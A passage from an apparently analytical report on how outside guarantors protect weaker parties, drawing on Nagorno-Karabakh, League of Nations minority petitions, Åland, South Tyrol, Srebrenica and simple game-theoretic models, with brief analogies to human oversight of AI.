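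The peacekeepers could not have stopped the Azerbaijani army, so the Armenians' safety depended on what Russia might do if Azerbaijan attacked. In March 2022, a month after Russia invaded Ukraine, Azerbaijani troops moved into Farukh, a village in the peacekeepers' zone, and Russia publicly accused Azerbaijan of violating the ceasefire. In December 2022 Azerbaijanis who called themselves environmental protesters blocked the Lachin corridor, and the peacekeepers did not clear it. In April 2023 Azerbaijan set up a checkpoint on the road. Food, fuel and medicine were running out by the summer.

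Azerbaijan attacked Nagorno-Karabakh on 19 September 2023. The region's Armenian authorities gave in within about a day and agreed to disband their forces. Azerbaijan apologised for the deaths of several Russian peacekeepers, including the deputy commander. More than 100,000 people, nearly the whole Armenian population of the region, fled to Armenia in the following days. The Russian contingent left in 2024, over a year before its first term was due to end.

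All three quantities had changed to the Armenians' disadvantage. Russia had very little local strength, and because it has no border with Armenia, it could not have sent reinforcements without the cooperation of Azerbaijan, Georgia or Iran. The war in Ukraine had taken most of the troops it could spare. Azerbaijan had a confident army and a close ally in Turkey.

But perhaps Russia lost interest more than strength. Western sanctions made Turkey more important to it as a trading partner, and Azerbaijan as a route to Iran. Vladimir Putin had signed a declaration of alliance with Azerbaijan's president two days before invading Ukraine. The Russian government also disliked Armenia's prime minister, Nikol Pashinyan, who had come to power through street protests and was moving closer to the West. In October 2022 Pashinyan recognised Azerbaijan's territorial integrity at a meeting in Prague, and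 Putin later argued that this had settled the region's status. The blockade is the best evidence for this explanation, because Russia did not need an army to reopen a road that civilians had blocked, and it could also have put economic pressure on Azerbaijan.

The timing of Azerbaijan's moves supports the explanation that Russia had lost strength. Azerbaijan attacked Armenia itself in September 2022, days after Ukraine routed Russian forces near Kharkiv, and the blockade began a month after Russia retreated from Kherson. This may be partly coincidence. Russia's loss of strength is also hard to separate from its loss of interest, because the war that used up its army also made it depend on Azerbaijan's goodwill. Russia probably did so little about the blockade mainly because it had lost interest, but Azerbaijan probably felt safe in trying it because Russia was weaker. If its army had been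 free, Russia might have cared just as little about the Karabakh Armenians, but Azerbaijan would have taken a bigger risk in relying on that.

### How often promises survive a change in power

In *Alliance Reliability in Times of War* (2003), the political scientist Brett Ashley Leeds studied the effects of such changes on a larger scale, using alliance commitments between 1816 and 1944. States kept their commitments when war came about 75 per cent of the time, though later estimates that include more recent wars are lower.

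Leeds reasons that forming an alliance is burdensome, so governments that expect to break their word have little reason to form one, and most that sign probably mean to comply. Violations should then occur mainly where something has changed since the signing or where a state loses little by breaking its promise. The data fit both expectations. Changes in a state's power or in how it makes policy strongly predicted violations. Non-democratic states and major powers, which Leeds argues lose less by going back on an agreement, were also more likely to violate theirs.

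The result for major powers makes choosing a guarantor difficult, because a state strong enough to restrain the stronger party is also the kind of state that suffers least from breaking its promise. Russia in 2023 had all of these risk factors except, perhaps, a change in how it made policy.

The 75 per cent figure does not apply directly to guarantees. An ally usually has an army and may be useful again in the next war, while a disarmed minority has less to offer and cannot punish desertion. This suggests that guarantors of minorities keep their word less often. However, Leeds could count only promises tested by war. If attackers choose victims whose allies look unreliable, as Fearon's selection argument implies, the untested promises may have been more reliable.

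### Why more guarantors can mean less protection

Adding guarantors can protect against weakness or drift, since one may still be strong when another is not. Several armies can also inflict a larger *L* than one. But each guarantor then has a reason to leave enforcement to the others, so *p* may fall.

The British government used this reasoning openly over Luxembourg in 1867. Its foreign secretary, Lord Stanley, at first objected to the collective guarantee that Prussia wanted, and agreed only after consulting the Cabinet. He then told Parliament that Britain was not bound "single-handed to make up the deficiencies of the rest," as quoted by The Spectator. Lord Derby repeated this position in July but, according to The Spectator, called it only the "technical" one and did not deny that honour might require Britain to act.

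The difference between a collective and an individual guarantee mattered in 1914. Germany occupied Luxembourg on 2 August, and when the French ambassador asked what Britain would do, the foreign secretary, Sir Edward Grey, referred him to the doctrine of 1867. Two days later, after Germany invaded Belgium, Britain went to war. Sir Henry Bulwer had told the Commons in July 1870, according to Hansard, that each power had bound itself separately to Belgium, so the failure of some did not release the others. Belgium also had a coast facing England and an army that fought back, so the wording was not the only reason Britain responded differently. But the collective guarantee gave the British government a respectable excuse for not defending Luxembourg that it did not have for Belgium.

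Game theorists call this free-rider problem the volunteer's dilemma. Suppose that each of *n* guarantors gains *b* if the terms are kept, that a guarantor loses *c*, which is less than *b*, by enforcing them, and that one guarantor is enough to do it. A sole guarantor will act, because it gains *b* − *c*. With several, each would prefer that another enforce the terms, and if they have not agreed who will, each may leave it to the others.

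Let *q* be the probability that any one of the *n* guarantors stays out. A guarantor that acts gets *b* − *c*. One that stays out gets *b* if at least one of the others acts, which happens with probability 1 − *q*<sup>*n*−1</sup>. In equilibrium the two expected payoffs are equal, so *q*<sup>*n*−1</sup> = *c*/*b*, and the probability that nobody acts is (*c*/*b*)<sup>*n*/(*n*−1)</sup>. If *c* is half of *b*, a sole guarantor always acts. With two guarantors, there is a 25 per cent chance that nobody acts. With six, each acts only about 13 per cent of the time, and the chance that nobody acts is about 44 per cent.

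The model leaves out a good deal, including that real guarantors want different things and can talk to each other, and that one may lead because everyone expects it to. If one army is not enough, the guarantors also have to divide the burden, which is harder than finding one volunteer. Gladstone's 1870 treaties avoided much of this difficulty by settling in advance who would fight beside whom.

Six powers were supposed to supervise the Ottoman Empire's treatment of its Armenians, but none volunteered to enforce the terms. Russia had occupied part of the Armenian homeland in the war of 1877–78, and its first peace treaty with the sultan linked the withdrawal of its troops to reforms there. The other powers did not want Russia to have this leverage, so the Congress of Berlin replaced the arrangement. According to Krasner and Froats, Article 61 of the Treaty of Berlin required the Ottoman government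 to carry out reforms in the Armenian provinces and protect the inhabitants against Circassians and Kurds. The government had to report its measures to the powers, which would "superintend their application". The sultan agreed in order to get the Russian troops out, and after they left, no power had an army in the provinces.

The six were Britain, France, Germany, Austria-Hungary, Italy and Russia. In 1880 they sent the sultan joint complaints, which he evaded, and none of them then forced reforms on him. The massacres of 1894 to 1896 killed at least 80,000 Armenians, and some estimates are several times higher. Britain's prime minister, Lord Salisbury, considered sending the fleet to Constantinople, but his colleagues and naval advisers feared a clash with Russia and France. Most of the victims also lived far inland, where the fleet could not have reached them.

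Free-riding is only part of the explanation, because some of the six guarantors did not want anyone to act. Russia feared that an autonomous Armenia would unsettle its own Armenian subjects, and Germany was courting the sultan. A guarantor acting alone had to worry about the other guarantors as well as the Ottoman army. A larger group can therefore include members who obstruct enforcement as well as members who leave it to others, and the sultan could take advantage of both.

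A good argument for having several guarantors is that they can restrain one another. A sole protector with an army on the spot can use the weaker party as a pretext, as Turkey did in Cyprus. By this standard the Congress of Berlin partly succeeded, because it stopped Russia from using the Armenians as a reason to stay, but it did not replace the Russian troops with anything.

The powers had managed this better in Lebanon, where one guarantor had a duty to send troops and the others had the power and a reason to make it withdraw them. After massacres of Christians there and in Damascus in 1860, the powers agreed with the sultan on a European force of up to 12,000 men. France would provide the first half at once, and the force was to leave after six months. The French wanted to stay longer and got a short extension, but the other powers, especially Britain, pressed them to go, and they left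 in June 1861. By then the powers and the sultan had agreed on a new government for Mount Lebanon under a Christian governor, whose appointment needed the powers' approval. That arrangement lasted until the First World War.

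## The weaker party's standing

If the government closes one of the highlanders' schools, the neighbour may not hear about it for months, or may prefer not to ask, even if it is willing and able to act. Much then depends on what the highlanders can do for themselves.

A weaker party has *legal standing* if it can start a procedure, such as a complaint to a tribunal, and be heard in it. It has *political standing* if it has allies inside the government's institutions, for example a highland party whose votes the governing coalition needs. It has *material standing* if it has weapons, revenue, a way out of the country, or control of something the government needs, such as the road to its main port. A group may have one of these without the others. The Syrian Kurds had an army and oil fields for years, but no court or council where they could bring a case against the Syrian government.

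### Petitioners at the League of Nations

Minorities under the League's protection had very little legal standing. *The International Protection of Minorities under the League of Nations* (United Nations, 1947) describes the procedure. The minority treaties let any member of the League's Council report a violation, but no member ever did, probably because that meant openly accusing another government. In practice every case began with a petition, usually from the minority.

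A petition only gave the Council information and did not oblige it to take up the case. The League's Secretary-General first rejected petitions that were anonymous, used violent language or asked for separation from the state. The accused government received the rest and had two months to comment. A committee, usually of three Council members, then considered the case in private. No committee ever heard a petitioner in person or sent anyone to investigate on site.

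If the case reached the Council, the accused government sat there with a vote and could block any decision, because the Council decided unanimously. The petitioner had no seat, since only the state counted as a party. Minorities also could not go to the Permanent Court of International Justice, which heard only states.

Petitioners might not learn why their petitions had failed. In March 1931 a member of the British Parliament asked why a committee had turned down a petition from three Macedonians. The minister, Hugh Dalton, replied that the League did not publish such reports without the consent of the government concerned (Hansard, 1931).

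*Mixed Commission for Upper Silesia* (Erpelding, 2017) cites a count of 950 petitions between the wars, of which the League admitted 758 and put only 16 on the Council's agenda. These figures understate what the system achieved, because the committees settled many cases informally with the governments. The United Nations study concluded that states had on the whole respected the minorities' rights, but it credited this mainly to political conditions, such as Czechoslovakia's democratic government and the influence of the great powers, rather than to the League's procedures. Petitions fell from 204 in the year ending May 1931 to 4 in 1938–39, even though minorities in Europe had no less reason to complain by then.

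Groups outside the minority treaties lacked even a right to petition under them. In 1923 Canada was trying to replace the hereditary council of the Six Nations, a Haudenosaunee (Iroquois) community in Ontario, with an elected one. The council's speaker, a Cayuga chief named Deskaheh, travelled to Geneva on a passport issued by the council, according to The Canadian Encyclopedia's *Deskaheh*. He wanted the League to recognise the Six Nations as a sovereign people. Ireland, Panama, Estonia and Persia supported his request to be heard, but Cultural Survival, an Indigenous rights organisation, says that Canada enlisted Britain to stop him. ICT's *Fight for the Line* recounts that he spoke to large audiences in European cities but never to the League. Canada installed the elected council in 1924, and Deskaheh died the next year. His supporters were small states that had little to gain from quarrelling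 with Britain, and he had no procedure for pursuing his case without them.

### Franz Bernheim's petition

Upper Silesia, an industrial region that the League divided between Germany and Poland, was an exception. In 1922 the two countries signed a convention protecting minorities on both sides of the new border for fifteen years. Erpelding explains that Article 147 let members of a minority petition the Council directly and required it to consider their petitions in public. *A Jewish “Nature Preserve”* (Karch 2013) adds that Upper Silesia was one of very few places where an individual could complain on behalf of a whole minority.

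Franz Bernheim, a German Jew, lost his job at a department store in German Upper Silesia on 30 April 1933, three months after Hitler came to power. By May he was in Prague, and Jewish organisations that wanted to challenge the Nazi laws sent a petition to the League in his name. The German delegate told the Council on 26 May that German laws could not override the country's international obligations, and blamed any violations on mistakes by junior officials (Hansard (1933)). Four days later Seán Lester, the Irish delegate who reported on minority questions, recommended that Germany reinstate Jews who had lost their work. According to Hansard, the German delegate refused on the grounds that Bernheim was not qualified to present the petition or to raise the general issue.

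The Council referred this objection to three jurists, who rejected it. JTA's *Jews Score Complete Victory over Germany As League Council Adopts Lester Report* describes intense private lobbying by Germany to keep the Council from going further. The case then passed to Felix Calonder, a former Swiss president who headed the convention's Mixed Commission in Upper Silesia. His opinions did not bind either government, but he could summon witnesses, take evidence under oath and investigate on site. He also accepted complaints from minority associations, reasoning that individuals often lacked the knowledge or money to complain, or were afraid to.

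Calonder reached a settlement for Bernheim and handled 47 more petitions from Jews who had lost their jobs. Sixteen led to reinstatement and 23 to settlements, while eight remained unresolved. In August 1934, at his suggestion, the head of German Upper Silesia proclaimed that laws making exceptions for "non-Aryans" had no force there. The Nuremberg Laws of 1935 did not apply in the region either (JTA, *Nuremberg Laws Not to Be Applied in Upper Silesia*, 1935). Karch cites a census that counted 9,228 Jews in Upper Silesia in June 1933. Nazi officials often enforced these protections reluctantly, but Erpelding reports that Jews suffered markedly less social exclusion there than elsewhere in Germany. The convention expired on 15 July 1937, and the anti-Jewish laws then took effect.

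The Nazi government complied even though it left the League in October 1933, most likely because Germany needed the convention too. Germans in Polish Upper Silesia filed 1,613 of the 2,283 petitions under Calonder's main procedure, and Jews filed 148. If Berlin had repudiated the convention, it would have exposed the German minority to Polish reprisals. German princes in the seventeenth century similarly had to consider their fellow believers abroad. Bernheim's legal standing let him start a case, but the ruling probably had an effect because Germany had its own interest in the convention.

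Individuals have more legal standing today. Since 1976, people in states that have accepted the procedure have been able to complain to the United Nations Human Rights Committee. Jackson Preece's *National Minority Rights Enforcement in Europe* describes the committee's decisions as reading like judgments without being legally binding. One of the first cases came from Canada, where Sandra Lovelace, a Maliseet woman, had lost her Indian status, and with it the right to live on her reserve, by marrying a non-Indigenous man. The committee found in her favour in 1981, and Canada changed the law in 1985. Lovelace had a complaint procedure that Deskaheh had lacked, but she also had allies in a Canadian women's movement that was already campaigning against the law.

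### The Åland Islands

The Åland Islands lie between Sweden and Finland. Nearly all of the roughly 20,000 islanders spoke Swedish when Finland became independent in 1917, and most wanted to join Sweden. Finland's parliament offered them self-government in 1920. The islanders rejected the offer, and Finland arrested two of their leaders for treason. Britain then brought the dispute to the League of Nations.

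In June 1921 the Council left the islands with Finland, on condition that Finland strengthen their self-government. Under terms agreed between Finland and Sweden, schools would teach in Swedish, land would stay in the islanders' hands, and newcomers would wait five years before voting in local elections. Finland also had to forward any complaint from the islands' parliament to the Council. This gave the islanders more legal standing than most minorities had, although, as the United Nations noted, the Council could still choose whether to consult the Permanent Court. The islanders apparently never used the procedure.

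The guarantee held as long as the League existed and, more unusually, the protections continued after the League dissolved. Finland renewed and extended the islands' self-government in 1951 and again in the 1990s, and its parliament cannot change the autonomy law unless the islands' parliament consents.

Sweden's support mattered most before 1921. Without it, the islanders would probably have had no hearing in Geneva, and Finland would probably have had less reason to improve its offer. The League's investigators had also suggested letting the islanders vote on leaving if Finland refused the guarantees, so Finland risked losing the islands. After 1921 Sweden accepted the decision and had little more to do. Local self-government then became the islanders' main protection, because they ran their own schools and did not need to ask anyone else to protect them.

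But Finland could have undone these arrangements after 1946, when the League no longer existed to object, and it chose not to. About a tenth of Finland's population spoke Swedish, many of them in senior positions, and the 1919 constitution had already made Swedish a national language. Finland also wanted good relations with Sweden. As Krasner and Froats would expect, the outside commitment had supporters inside the country, so Åland is weak evidence of what a guarantor could do against an unwilling state.

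### South Tyrol

Italy was a much less willing party in South Tyrol, a mostly German-speaking province it took from Austria after the First World War. Mussolini's government closed the German schools. In 1939 he and Hitler agreed that the inhabitants must either move to the Reich or stay and accept assimilation, and about 75,000 left. Germany, then the kin-state (the state whose people share the minority's language or culture), wanted Mussolini's friendship more than it wanted to protect the South Tyroleans.

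In September 1946 the foreign ministers of Austria and Italy, Karl Gruber and Alcide De Gasperi, signed an agreement promising German speakers in South Tyrol schools in their own language, equal access to public jobs and regional self-government. The Allies attached it to Italy's peace treaty. But in 1948 Italy gave most of the powers of self-government to a larger region with an Italian-speaking majority. That majority could outvote the South Tyroleans on nearly everything, so the guarantee was failing by this report's definitions.

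The South Tyroleans had their own party, the South Tyrolean People's Party, with seats in the Italian parliament. In 1957 it held a rally of about 35,000 people to demand self-government for the province alone. Austria, which had regained full sovereignty in 1955, took the dispute to the United Nations General Assembly. In 1960 and 1961 the Assembly urged Austria and Italy to negotiate. Meanwhile a militant group was bombing electricity pylons, and the violence killed about twenty people over the following decades.

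In 1961 Italy set up a commission of nineteen members, eight of them from South Tyrol's German and Ladin minorities. Its work led to a package of 137 measures, which the South Tyrolean People's Party narrowly approved in 1969. A new statute in 1972 moved most powers to the province, which today keeps about nine-tenths of the taxes raised there. Joint commissions of state and local representatives drafted the detailed rules, so the minority had a formal part in carrying out the terms. Completing the package took another twenty years, and in 1992 Austria told the United Nations that the dispute was over.

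Austria's help was more important here than Sweden's had been in Åland, because Italy probably would not have reopened the question without the embarrassment in New York. But Austria was far too weak to coerce Italy. The settlement also depended on Italian politicians, above all Aldo Moro, who came to think that self-government would be safer than continued unrest. Historians still disagree about whether the bombs hastened the settlement or delayed it. Once the province had its own powers and revenue, it needed Austria's involvement much less.

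*Blood and borders* (Kemp, Popovski and Thakur, 2011) poses the dilemma that a kin-state has the strongest interest in protecting a minority abroad, but its intervention often makes the conflict worse. These cases suggest that intervention is less likely to worsen the conflict when the kin-state seeks better terms for the minority within the existing border. Sweden and Austria were asking for this by the time their disputes were settled, but Hitler never wanted it for the Sudeten Germans.

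### Standing as a substitute for outside force

Walter noticed a related pattern in civil war settlements. The more power of its own a settlement left each side, the weaker the outside guarantee could be. The agreements that ended wars in Sudan in 1972 and Lebanon in 1958 are near opposite ends of this range.

| | Sudan, 1972 | Lebanon, 1958 |
|---|---|---|
| Political terms | A southern regional government, protected by the constitution | A cabinet of two government and two opposition leaders, half of them Muslim and half Christian |
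| Revenue | Enough tax revenue for the south to manage without northern help | No provision |
| Army | A southern command divided equally between northerners and southerners | No provision |
| Outside guarantee | The Ethiopian emperor's personal promise | About 14,000 American troops in the country |

The earlier inequality shows why this might be so. Let *R* be the expected loss that the weaker party can inflict by its own means, for example by fighting, withholding taxes or bringing down a coalition. The stronger party benefits from a breach only if *G* is greater than *p* × *L* + *R*. If a breach is worth 10 to the stronger party and the weaker party can make it lose 7, the guarantor has to threaten an expected loss of only 3, instead of the 10 needed if the weaker party could do nothing.

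A means of escape can protect a weaker party, as weapons can. In Zimbabwe in 1979, many of the rebels' assembly camps were close to the borders with Mozambique and Zambia so that the fighters could escape if the government attacked. White settlers kept the right to hold British citizenship as well. These arrangements only reduced the danger, and the rebels signed only after Britain agreed to send about 1,200 Commonwealth troops.

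Walter argues that internal terms alone were not enough. Nigeria's government offered the Ibo rebels an amnesty, a fair share of federal jobs and mostly Ibo police in Ibo areas. No outsider guaranteed the offer, the Ibos still feared a massacre, and the war went on until they lost.

The pattern rests on very few cases. Only six of Walter's settlements had an outside guarantee, and she classes only Sudan's guarantee as weak. She also found that weaker guarantees tended to occur with more destructive wars, whose survivors may have been more willing to keep the peace on any terms. And the Sudanese settlement collapsed in 1983. The mechanism is still plausible if the weaker party keeps what gives it power. It can lose that power, for example if the government builds a second road to its port, and human leverage over AI might shrink in a similar way.

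### Whether protection encourages rebellion

Giving a weak group more power and a protector may also make it reckless. This would be moral hazard, the tendency to take more risks when someone else will bear part of the loss. In *The Moral Hazard of Humanitarian Intervention* (2008), the political scientist Alan Kuperman argues that when a group expects outsiders to rescue it, its leaders may start a rebellion they could not win alone. The state retaliates against civilians, and help may arrive too late or not at all. On this view, a norm of protecting the weak can cause some of the massacres it is meant to prevent.

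Kuperman's best evidence comes from Kosovo, where the Albanian majority resisted Serbian rule peacefully for most of the 1990s. The Kosovo Liberation Army (KLA) then began killing Serbian police and officials. Hashim Thaçi, one of its leaders, later told the BBC that the KLA had known its attacks would bring retaliation against civilians. Serbia retaliated, and in 1999 NATO bombed it until its forces left Kosovo. Kuperman also interviewed leaders in Bosnia and concluded that hopes of foreign help had encouraged them to declare independence in 1992, despite the danger of war.

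The Kosovo evidence shows that some leaders did think this way, but more had changed than their hopes of rescue. Serbia had taken away the province's self-government in 1989 and driven Albanians out of public jobs. When the Albanian state collapsed in 1997, looters emptied its arsenals, and cheap rifles crossed the border. In *On the Limits of Moral Hazard* (2012), Alex Bellamy and Paul Williams replied to Kuperman that his theory implies rebellions and mass killings should have become more common as the idea of intervention spread, but they had not. The theory also doesn't apply to victims who provoked nobody, such as the Jews of Upper Silesia.

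Rupen Cetinyan already raised a more basic objection in *Ethnic Bargaining in the Shadow of Third-Party Intervention* (2002). Governments can also see when a minority has a powerful backer, and can offer it more to avoid a war. Outside support should therefore change the terms a minority demands and obtains more than it changes the chance of conflict. Cetinyan found the argument broadly consistent with data on ethnic groups around the world.

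In a simple bargaining model, a group and a government dispute something worth 1. The group would win a war with probability *w*, and each side would lose 0.1 by fighting, whoever won. The group will accept any share of at least *w* − 0.1, and the government will concede up to *w* + 0.1. If *w* is 0.2, they can agree on any share between 0.1 and 0.3. If a foreign protector raises *w* to 0.5, they can agree on any share between 0.4 and 0.6. The group gets much more, but the range of shares both sides would accept is as wide as before.

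The room for a bargain disappears if the two sides disagree about whether the protector will come. A group that counts on help and puts *w* at 0.5 will demand at least 0.4, while a government that thinks the protector is bluffing and puts *w* at 0.2 will offer at most 0.3. This helps reconcile Kuperman's and Cetinyan's arguments, since a clear promise of protection mostly shifts the terms of the bargain, while a vague one may lead to war. However, the model assumes that both sides will keep any agreement. A government that expects a protected minority to use self-government as a step towards secession may prefer to fight early.

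Guarantors can also reduce the temptation to provoke violence. Kuperman suggests that outsiders should refuse to help armed rebels unless the state's response is grossly disproportionate, and should do more to support peaceful movements. A guarantor of specific terms can go further and protect the weaker party only if it keeps its side of the agreement. The guarantor may need its own reason to enforce that condition. In 1967 Italy blocked Austria's negotiations with the European Economic Community because of the attacks in South Tyrol, and this gave Austria good reason to police its side of the border.

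Strictness alone would have done little for the Kosovo Albanians. Their peaceful movement ran its own schools and clinics for years, but the 1995 Dayton talks that ended the Bosnian war did not address Kosovo's status. Many Kosovo Albanians concluded that only violence would get them a hearing.

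## Monitoring

A weaker party that gets a hearing still has to show what happened to it. Suppose a highland village burns down. The neighbour has to learn of the fire, then find out whether soldiers, bandits or the villagers themselves started it. Even if the government has closed the road, the news has to reach someone who can act on it before the soldiers reach the next village.

Monitoring therefore involves four tasks: *noticing* a breach, *attributing* it to whoever committed it, *reporting* it without the stronger party's permission, and doing all this *before the harm is irreversible*. Suppose that noticing, attributing and reporting each succeed 80 per cent of the time, provided the step before has succeeded. A guarantor that acts on every report will then act on only about half of all breaches, and a well-informed government will put *p* no higher than that. A guarantor that learns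 of a breach late can still punish it, which may deter the next one, but it cannot reverse any deaths the breach has caused.

Success at all four tasks is not enough to protect anyone. The blockade of the Lachin corridor, for example, lasted nine months even though people around the world could see it happening.

### Angola and Mozambique

The UN made similar promises to monitor demobilisation in Angola and Mozambique, but only the Mozambican guarantee held. The missions themselves were very different.

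| | Angola, 1991–92 | Mozambique, 1992–94 |
|---|---|---|
| Military personnel | About 350 unarmed observers | Over 6,000 troops and about 350 observers |
| Police | About 125 | About 1,100 |
| Who ran the monitoring | Joint teams from the two armies, which the UN checked | A commission with a UN chairman |
| Election | On schedule, with demobilisation unfinished | A year late, after demobilisation |

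In Angola, a country more than twice the size of France, the UN's observers could count the men and rifles that arrived at the assembly camps but had no means of searching for those that never came. The head of the mission, Margaret Anstee, compared her job to flying a jumbo jet with fuel for a much smaller plane.

Even so, the mission noticed the most important breaches. Before the election of September 1992, the UN reported that demobilisation was far behind schedule. The rebel movement UNITA had kept much of its army together, and the government was moving soldiers into a new paramilitary police force. The monitors had no power to postpone the vote, and the governments behind the peace process did not insist on a delay, so the election went ahead. When UNITA's leader, Jonas Savimbi, came second and alleged fraud, the UN investigated and found none large enough to have changed the result.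 Full-scale war resumed within weeks.

The parties' aims also differed. Savimbi had expected to win, the loser of the presidential election would get very little, and diamonds could pay for an army. In Mozambique, the rebel movement Renamo had lost most of its South African support, drought had left its fighters hungry, and a UN trust fund was paying to turn it into a political party. Both Mozambican sides also cheated by hiding weapons, which the UN was still finding after the election. Aldo Ajello, who headed the mission, had expected this and cared more about making sure nobody would want to use them. The war did not restart, which suggests that undetected weapons are not enough on their own to restart one.

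But the larger mission did affect what the parties could do. Because of what had happened in Angola, the UN insisted on demobilisation before the vote. When Renamo's leader, Afonso Dhlakama, announced a boycott on the eve of the election, he had little of his army left, and he returned to the race within a day or so. Savimbi probably chose war because of his aims, but he was still able to fight because the Angolan settlement, including its monitoring, was weak. Two cases can't show how much each factor mattered, so statistical studies of peacekeeping are useful. Mozambique's disarmament was also incomplete, which mattered later. Dwyer notes that low-scale fighting with Renamo broke out in 2013, and that an agreement the next year provided for its fighters to join the national army.

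### Srebrenica

During the Bosnian war, Bosniacs (Bosnian Muslims) defended Srebrenica, a town in eastern Bosnia surrounded by Bosnian Serb forces. By March 1993 a Serb offensive had driven 50,000 to 60,000 people into about 150 square kilometres. The UN's commander in Bosnia told a crowd there that they were under UN protection and that he would not abandon them.

The most detailed official account of what followed is the United Nations' *The fall of Srebrenica* (1999), which draws on classified UN files. Kofi Annan, who submitted it as Secretary-General, had been in charge of UN peacekeeping for much of the war.

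On 16 April 1993 the Security Council demanded that all parties treat Srebrenica as a safe area, but it gave UN troops no mandate or resources to make the Serbs comply. In two agreements that spring, the Bosniacs promised to hand their weapons to the UN and the Serbs promised to withdraw their heavy weapons. The Bosniacs partly disarmed, but the Serbs never withdrew their heavy weapons.

In June the Council gave the force a mandate to "deter attacks", avoiding the words "protect" and "defend". The force commander estimated that he needed about 34,000 more troops to deter attacks by strength. The Council approved 7,600 and relied on the threat of air power. But Annan (2000), in *Srebrenica Tragedy Will Forever Haunt United Nations History, Says Secretary-General*, acknowledged that the victims at Srebrenica "had been led to believe that the United Nations would ensure their safety."

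By early 1995 a Dutch battalion had about 600 soldiers in the Srebrenica enclave, half of them infantry. They watched a boundary some 50 kilometres long from eight observation posts, with about seven soldiers at each and large gaps between them. The soldiers often heard shooting but could rarely tell who had started it. The Serb army they were observing also limited how many of them there were and how far they could travel. In February it cut off their fuel, so they patrolled on foot. From late April it let no Dutch soldier in or out, which left about 150 stranded on leave.

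In June the Dutch commander warned in writing that his battalion could no longer respond to events. He wrote again three weeks later, but neither report seems to have reached the mission's leaders in Zagreb. On 4 July an aid worker saw tanks and heavy weapons near the enclave and sent a colleague a coded warning, which the battalion received. But UN military observers had just described the area as less tense, and no government had passed on intelligence of the attack that would begin on 6 July.

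| July 1995 | What people on the spot knew | What happened higher up |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | Serb tanks fire on a Dutch post, and the Dutch commander asks for air support | Officers in Sarajevo discourage the request. UN officials in New York meet the governments supplying troops, unaware of the attack |
| 8 | Serbs capture two posts | The Secretary-General meets his top commanders in Geneva, and nobody mentions the attack |
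| 9 | UN observers judge that the Serbs could take the whole enclave | The mission's leaders first learn how serious the attack is |
| 12–13 | Serbs separate the men from the women, and Dutch soldiers find nine bodies, shot in the back | At least five written messages express alarm, but few of the soldiers' own sightings go up the chain of command |
| 14–17 | Serbs execute thousands of prisoners at sites closed to outsiders | International negotiators meet the Serb commander, Ratko Mladić, unaware of the mass executions |

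The Security Council also received wrong information about who was responsible for attacks. Early on 10 July, an explosion drove a Dutch armoured vehicle off the road, and the officer in charge reported that a Bosniac hand grenade had caused it. By one o'clock he had established that a Serb tank was probably responsible and had sent a correction, but the Council still heard the first version. One member asked for someone to check it, but apparently nobody did. The United Nations report attributes some errors of this kind to poor information from the field, and others to a habit of assuming that both sides were equally at fault.

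The town fell on 11 July. NATO aircraft dropped two bombs that afternoon but stopped after Serb forces threatened to kill their Dutch captives and shell the refugees. Over the following days, Serb forces killed about 8,000 Bosniak men and boys.

Dutch soldiers tried to escort the buses that took people away, but the Serbs seized their vehicles and kept them from following the men, so they did not see the mass executions. They also reported little of what they did see, although some of them had the means to report it at once. On 18 July UN headquarters complained that refugees and journalists were describing atrocities, while its own force had sent nothing on the subject. The first official UN report to raise the possibility of mass executions is dated 22 August. The United Nations accepts in its report that prompt, detailed reporting might have saved some lives, but there was very little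 time because the systematic executions began in the early hours of 14 July.

Better information might have helped more in the first days of the attack. Documents from Serb sources suggest that the Serbs had limited aims at first, and decided to take the whole enclave only after they advanced more easily than expected. They were watching for a response while the people who could have ordered one did not know that anything serious was happening.

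Lack of information was probably not the main problem, though. On 14 July the Serbs told the UN that they would attack Žepa, a neighbouring safe area, at two o'clock that afternoon, and it fell by the end of the month. The report concludes that more accurate briefings might not have changed the Security Council's response much, because many members had their own sources. Annan had an interest in this conclusion, because the inaccurate briefings came from the UN's own officials, but Žepa is good evidence for it. The force on the ground was too weak to stop an attack, and the governments that had sent it feared for their soldiers. The monitors' presence therefore gave those governments a reason not to use air power, the enclave's only protection.

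### The High Commissioner on National Minorities

The monitors in Srebrenica arrived during a war, whereas the OSCE's High Commissioner on National Minorities tries to begin while the two sides are still arguing about laws and schools. Max van der Stoel, a former Dutch foreign minister, became the first commissioner at the end of 1992. According to Jackson Preece, he could visit any member state and gather information from anyone except those who practised or publicly condoned violence. He could also act on his own initiative, so a government could not stop him by withholding its vote. In return for these powers, he worked confidentially.

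A dispute in Estonia tested van der Stoel within months. Nearly a third of the population was Russian. Most had come under Soviet rule or had parents who did, and few had Estonian citizenship. In June 1993 parliament passed a Law on Aliens that required non-citizens to apply for new residence permits, and many feared expulsion. Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, criticised Estonia's treatment of the minority. Estonia's president, Lennart Meri, delayed signing the law and asked van der Stoel and the Council of Europe, a human-rights organisation, for their opinions. Parliament then amended the law, and the government opened round-table talks with the Russian minority.

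Two mainly Russian-speaking towns, Narva and Sillamäe, went ahead with referendums on autonomy in July. Van der Stoel travelled between the two sides and obtained the government's assurance that it would not stop the voting by force, and the towns' assurance that they would accept the supreme court's ruling on whether it was legal. The court ruled against them, and they complied.

Jackson Preece counts the Estonian dispute as a success, but cautions that van der Stoel's advice was not binding and depended on the parties' willingness to cooperate. Estonia had good reason to listen because it wanted to join Western institutions and had a much larger neighbour looking for grievances. His advice would probably have achieved less with a government that did not want Western approval or calm on its border.

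Working in confidence also has disadvantages. Jackson Preece acknowledges that the rule can look designed more to reassure governments than to protect minorities, and that researchers cannot always find out what van der Stoel did, let alone whether it worked. Critics can also reasonably object that quiet diplomacy hides breaches. A government may go on mistreating a minority while appearing to cooperate, and neither the minority nor potential guarantors may learn what the commissioner found.

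Van der Stoel could go public by issuing a formal early warning to the member states. He did so only once in more than eight years, over Macedonia in 1999. Perhaps few other disputes were dangerous enough, or perhaps he thought governments would stop talking to him if he did so more often. Open procedures were not much tougher at the time. In the OSCE's review conferences in the early 1990s, Western governments generally gave the new democracies the benefit of the doubt because they feared destabilising them.

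### Independence and speed

A monitor needs access, supplies and a line of communication that the stronger party cannot cut. A government can easily remove monitors who lack these. In 1993, Jackson Preece reports, Serbia and Montenegro expelled OSCE missions from Kosovo and two other regions, and refused visas to another mission that was to investigate human-rights violations. The League's committees had depended on petitions and on the accused government's reply, and governments that test AI models may be in a similar position if the developer decides what they can examine. Some methods, such as aerial photography, need no permission. In August 1995 the United States showed the Security Council aerial photographs of what appeared to be mass graves near Srebrenica, weeks after the victims had been killed.

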